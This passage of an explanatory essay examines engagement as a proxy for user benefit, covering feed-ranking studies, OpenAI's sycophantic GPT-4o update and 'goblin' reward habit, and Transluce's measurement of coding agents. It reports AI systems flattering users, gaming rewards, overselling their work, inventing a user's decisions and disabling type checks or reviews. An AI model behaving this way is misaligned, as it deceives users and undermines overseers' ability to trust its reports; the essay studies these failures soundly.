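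- **p** is the chance, after each post, that the impulsive side goes straight on to the next one.

Once the considered side has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it, but the user can't leave until the impulsive side loses interest. The averages for a visit are:

posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts the user wanted and the second covers the extra ones. If the benefit would be negative, the user doesn't open the app.

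Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The user then wants ten posts on average and gains 1 from each.

| Impulsive pull of the posts (p) | Average posts seen | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user has quit) | 0 |

A platform that maximises visit length will stop at 20 posts, where the user gains nothing. If it goes slightly further, the user suddenly quits after a long period of rising engagement.

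Better content can produce the same engagement figures. If the posts had no impulsive pull but the considered side stayed interested for twice as long (q = 0.95), visits would also average 20 posts, but the benefit would be 20 instead of 0. The platform can't use the length of visits to tell these cases apart, and neither could a well-meaning browser add-on that re-ranked the feed using the same data.

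More engagement can also help up to a point, because posts that are hard to stop reading may be more enjoyable too. Suppose v = 2 + 0.4p. The benefit then rises from 10 to 11 as visits lengthen from 10 posts to 11, but falls to zero at about 24 posts.

In this model, heavy optimisation leaves users worse off than the original feed did, but never worse off than they would be with no feed, because the considered side correctly predicts whether a visit is worthwhile. Real people may predict this badly. The model also assumes that the considered side's preferences are the real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that normative assumptions of this kind can't be derived from behaviour alone. Finally, the model doesn't measure how strong the impulsive pull of any actual feed is. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms could use even small amounts of other data to work out which kind of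 content they have.

### What people say they want to see

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they gathered the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each of these tweets, presented in random order.

Earlier studies often found that angry posts get more engagement, but people may choose to follow angry accounts. Comparing the ranking with the newest tweets from followed accounts largely removes this explanation. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations, and a positive number means the ranking's tweets scored higher.

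| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | 0.06 | −0.18 |

If the answers followed bell curves, a random tweet from the ranking would be angrier than a random tweet from the newest ones about 63% of the time. It would be more welcome only 52% of the time, or 45% if both were political. The ranked tweets were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24), and the political ones made readers feel worse about those opponents (0.17).

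This harm was measured, but it is mild and may be brief. Twitter's own tests had shown the ranking made people spend more time on the site, yet it gave them political tweets they wanted less than the newest ones. For tweets in general, the ranking did slightly better than no ranking, and readers reported a little more happiness (0.12), so engagement was a poor proxy but not a useless one. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole.

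The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by taking the roughly 20 tweets each person had judged and keeping the ten they most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The simulated feed also had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents.

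People may therefore deliberately choose a feed that confirms their views, in which case asking them what they want will fix some problems and worsen others. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets was a small change, but it sharply reduced hostility without showing readers more from their own side. A real platform could also choose from far more than 20 tweets, and might find polite ones from the other side that people would welcome.

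Stated preferences are another proxy. People answer surveys far less often than they click, and they may give the answers they think the researcher wants. Many platforms use survey answers in their rankings to some extent, and experts from seven of them agreed at a workshop that this can help keep users.

Some kinds of engagement may be worse proxies than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 715 American X users said they held, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (average correlation 0.30). But among posts from those accounts, X's ranking tended to promote values that mattered less to the user (−0.15).

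Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies matched them much less, perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. X may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, all else being equal, a post with a 4% chance of getting a reply would rank above one the user was certain to like.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 of the 961 actions that Epstein and colleagues analysed. The mismatch between the ranking and people's values was also much weaker for Republicans than for Democrats, and a second study found a slight match for Republicans.

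### Whether feeds change opinions

During the 2020 US election, researchers moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more untrustworthy content on both platforms, so the ranking had evidently reduced one kind of bad content while increasing another. The change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

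Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, point out that switching off a ranked feed may not undo the effects it has already had. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. The table covers those who had used the chronological feed before the study.

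| | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had a negative opinion of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

People who instead moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change. The researchers attribute this to the ranked feed leading people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after they switch it off. This could also explain the earlier result on Facebook and Instagram, where users had already spent years with a ranked feed.

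The shift in opinion is real, but calling it a harm requires a view about which opinions are better. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, party allegiance or how much people disliked the other party. The experiment also doesn't show that pursuing engagement caused the political tilt, since a platform's ranking can also reflect its owner's aims. However, an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

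Only about a quarter of the participants had used the chronological feed beforehand, and people who choose it may react differently from others. But if the effect is typical, it matters because of the number of users. A rise of 5.5 percentage points is small for any one person, but it means 55,000 people in every million change their answer.

### An update that flattered its users

A chatbot can be tuned for approval more directly than a feed, because it writes new text for each user instead of choosing among existing posts. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

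OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) attributed the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed three days later with more detail. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to the model's memory of past conversations and to its training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

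For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than an honest one on the main reward but 3 points more on users' thumbs ratings. If the ratings have 10% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.6 points lower overall. If they have 30%, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the main reward still counts for more than twice as much as the ratings.

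OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release:

- Its automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem.

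OpenAI trusted users' reactions over testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was a weak check because it measured users' thumbs ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model, and training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs up. If users approve of flattery, a flattering model will score better in a trial that measures approval. Similarly, customers in the shopping experiment rated a misleading assistant highly until they learned what they had bought.

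The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on those ratings. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release because of such impressions even when the metrics look good, and that it will add tests for sycophancy. Its explanation of what caused the flattery is less certain than its account of the checks. The company called the explanation an early assessment, and didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to see whether the flattery disappeared.

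The harm in this case is plausible, but nobody has measured it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them. Nobody was hurt in the test, but a person with an eating disorder could have received the same reply.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and noted that no single default personality could suit them all. If one user in 100,000 received dangerous encouragement during the few days the update was live, that would be as many as 5,000 people. A trial with a few thousand users would probably have included no such cases.

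### The goblins

Another faulty reward at OpenAI caused only an odd habit, but the habit spread further than the flattery had. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and it rose again with GPT-5.4.

Users could give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, which was supposed to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. This setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Goblins were therefore mentioned about 78 times as often per response as under all other settings combined.

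During training, a separate reward encouraged the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them. The designers wanted playfulness, and mentioning creatures was an easy way to get a high score.

The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but as training went on, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI also used some of the models' own answers as examples for later training. These answers included many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, so each round of training could reinforce the habit.

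OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then, OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 although it never offered the Nerdy personality. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reported that OpenAI had to explicitly instruct the model not to mention such creatures.

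A stray mention of goblins does users little harm, but a more damaging habit could spread the same way, from a reward meant for one personality to answers given without that personality, and perhaps to later models. The goblins were unusually easy to trace because anyone can search for the word, which wouldn't work for a slight tendency to agree with users or to sound more certain than the evidence allows. OpenAI's evidence that the habit spread this way is indirect. It shows that the reward favoured goblins and that mentions rose both with and without the Nerdy instructions, but not how much of the increase in GPT-5.5 came from reused answers.

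### Overstated success in real coding sessions

People who use coding agents often judge the work by the agent's own report, because they don't have time to check every change. An agent that claims too much may therefore win more approval than one that admits its failures. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, examined how often agents overstate their work in ordinary use rather than in benchmark tests. It covered about 8,600 sessions from the public collection SWE-chat and from Transluce's staff.

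Transluce looked for "overselling" and "monitor evasion". Overselling means leading the user to believe the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the session supports. Monitor evasion means weakening tests or reviews without permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code into a live product.

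| | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Many of the milder cases did little damage. One agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't see the page, but the user could check the link at a glance. In a severe case, an agent was supposed to ask a user to make a series of design decisions, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up the missing answers and saved them as the user's decisions, for other agents to follow. The user noticed and the agent's work was undone, so even a severe case doesn't always cause lasting damage.

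A language model made these judgements using detailed written rules, and a second model challenged every verdict of "severe". Transluce designed this process mainly to avoid wrongly labelling cases as severe, and may have missed severe cases that the transcripts didn't make clear. It also chose not to measure laziness, because it is difficult to prove that an agent could have done more.

The large gap between the two columns shows how much the rates depend on who uses the agents and for what. One person's sessions produced 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half the total, possibly because that person had set unusually explicit rules for reviewing code. Without those cases, the rate would fall from 1.9% to about 1.1%. Sessions with no tests or reviews can't contain any evasion, and some users seemed content for the agent to skip the usual checks.

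These rates are per session, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's much lower figure of fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions for Claude Mythos 5.1. If each session contained 100 completions, a 0.01% rate per completion would mean that about 1% of sessions contained at least one unwanted action. The studies also covered different models and counted different things, so even after this adjustment the figures don't show which agents behave better.

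Severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions is rare enough to encourage trust, but it can still cause trouble, since someone who ran ten sessions a week would meet about nine cases a year. Transluce measured the agents' behaviour but not the resulting losses, so most of the harm remains plausible but unmeasured. In some sessions, however, unreviewed code did reach shared projects.

The transcripts can't show whether training for approval caused the overselling, but they contain some evidence about why the agents evaded monitors. In their written reasoning, the agents often described skipping a check as "pragmatic" when a change looked small, which suggests they were trying to finish the task more than planning to deceive. One agent found type errors in its test files and decided to turn off type checking there instead of fixing the errors.

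The results also do not settle whether more capable agents oversell less. Claude Opus 4.7 oversold in 17.4% of its public sessions, Opus 4.6 in 34.5%, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 62.2%. But the figures for Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 come from fewer than 50 sessions each, and people had given the models different work. Monitor evasion did not follow a similar pattern, with a rate of 6.0% for Opus 4.5 and 16.0% for the newer Opus 4.6. A fair comparison would require replaying the same tasks with each model.
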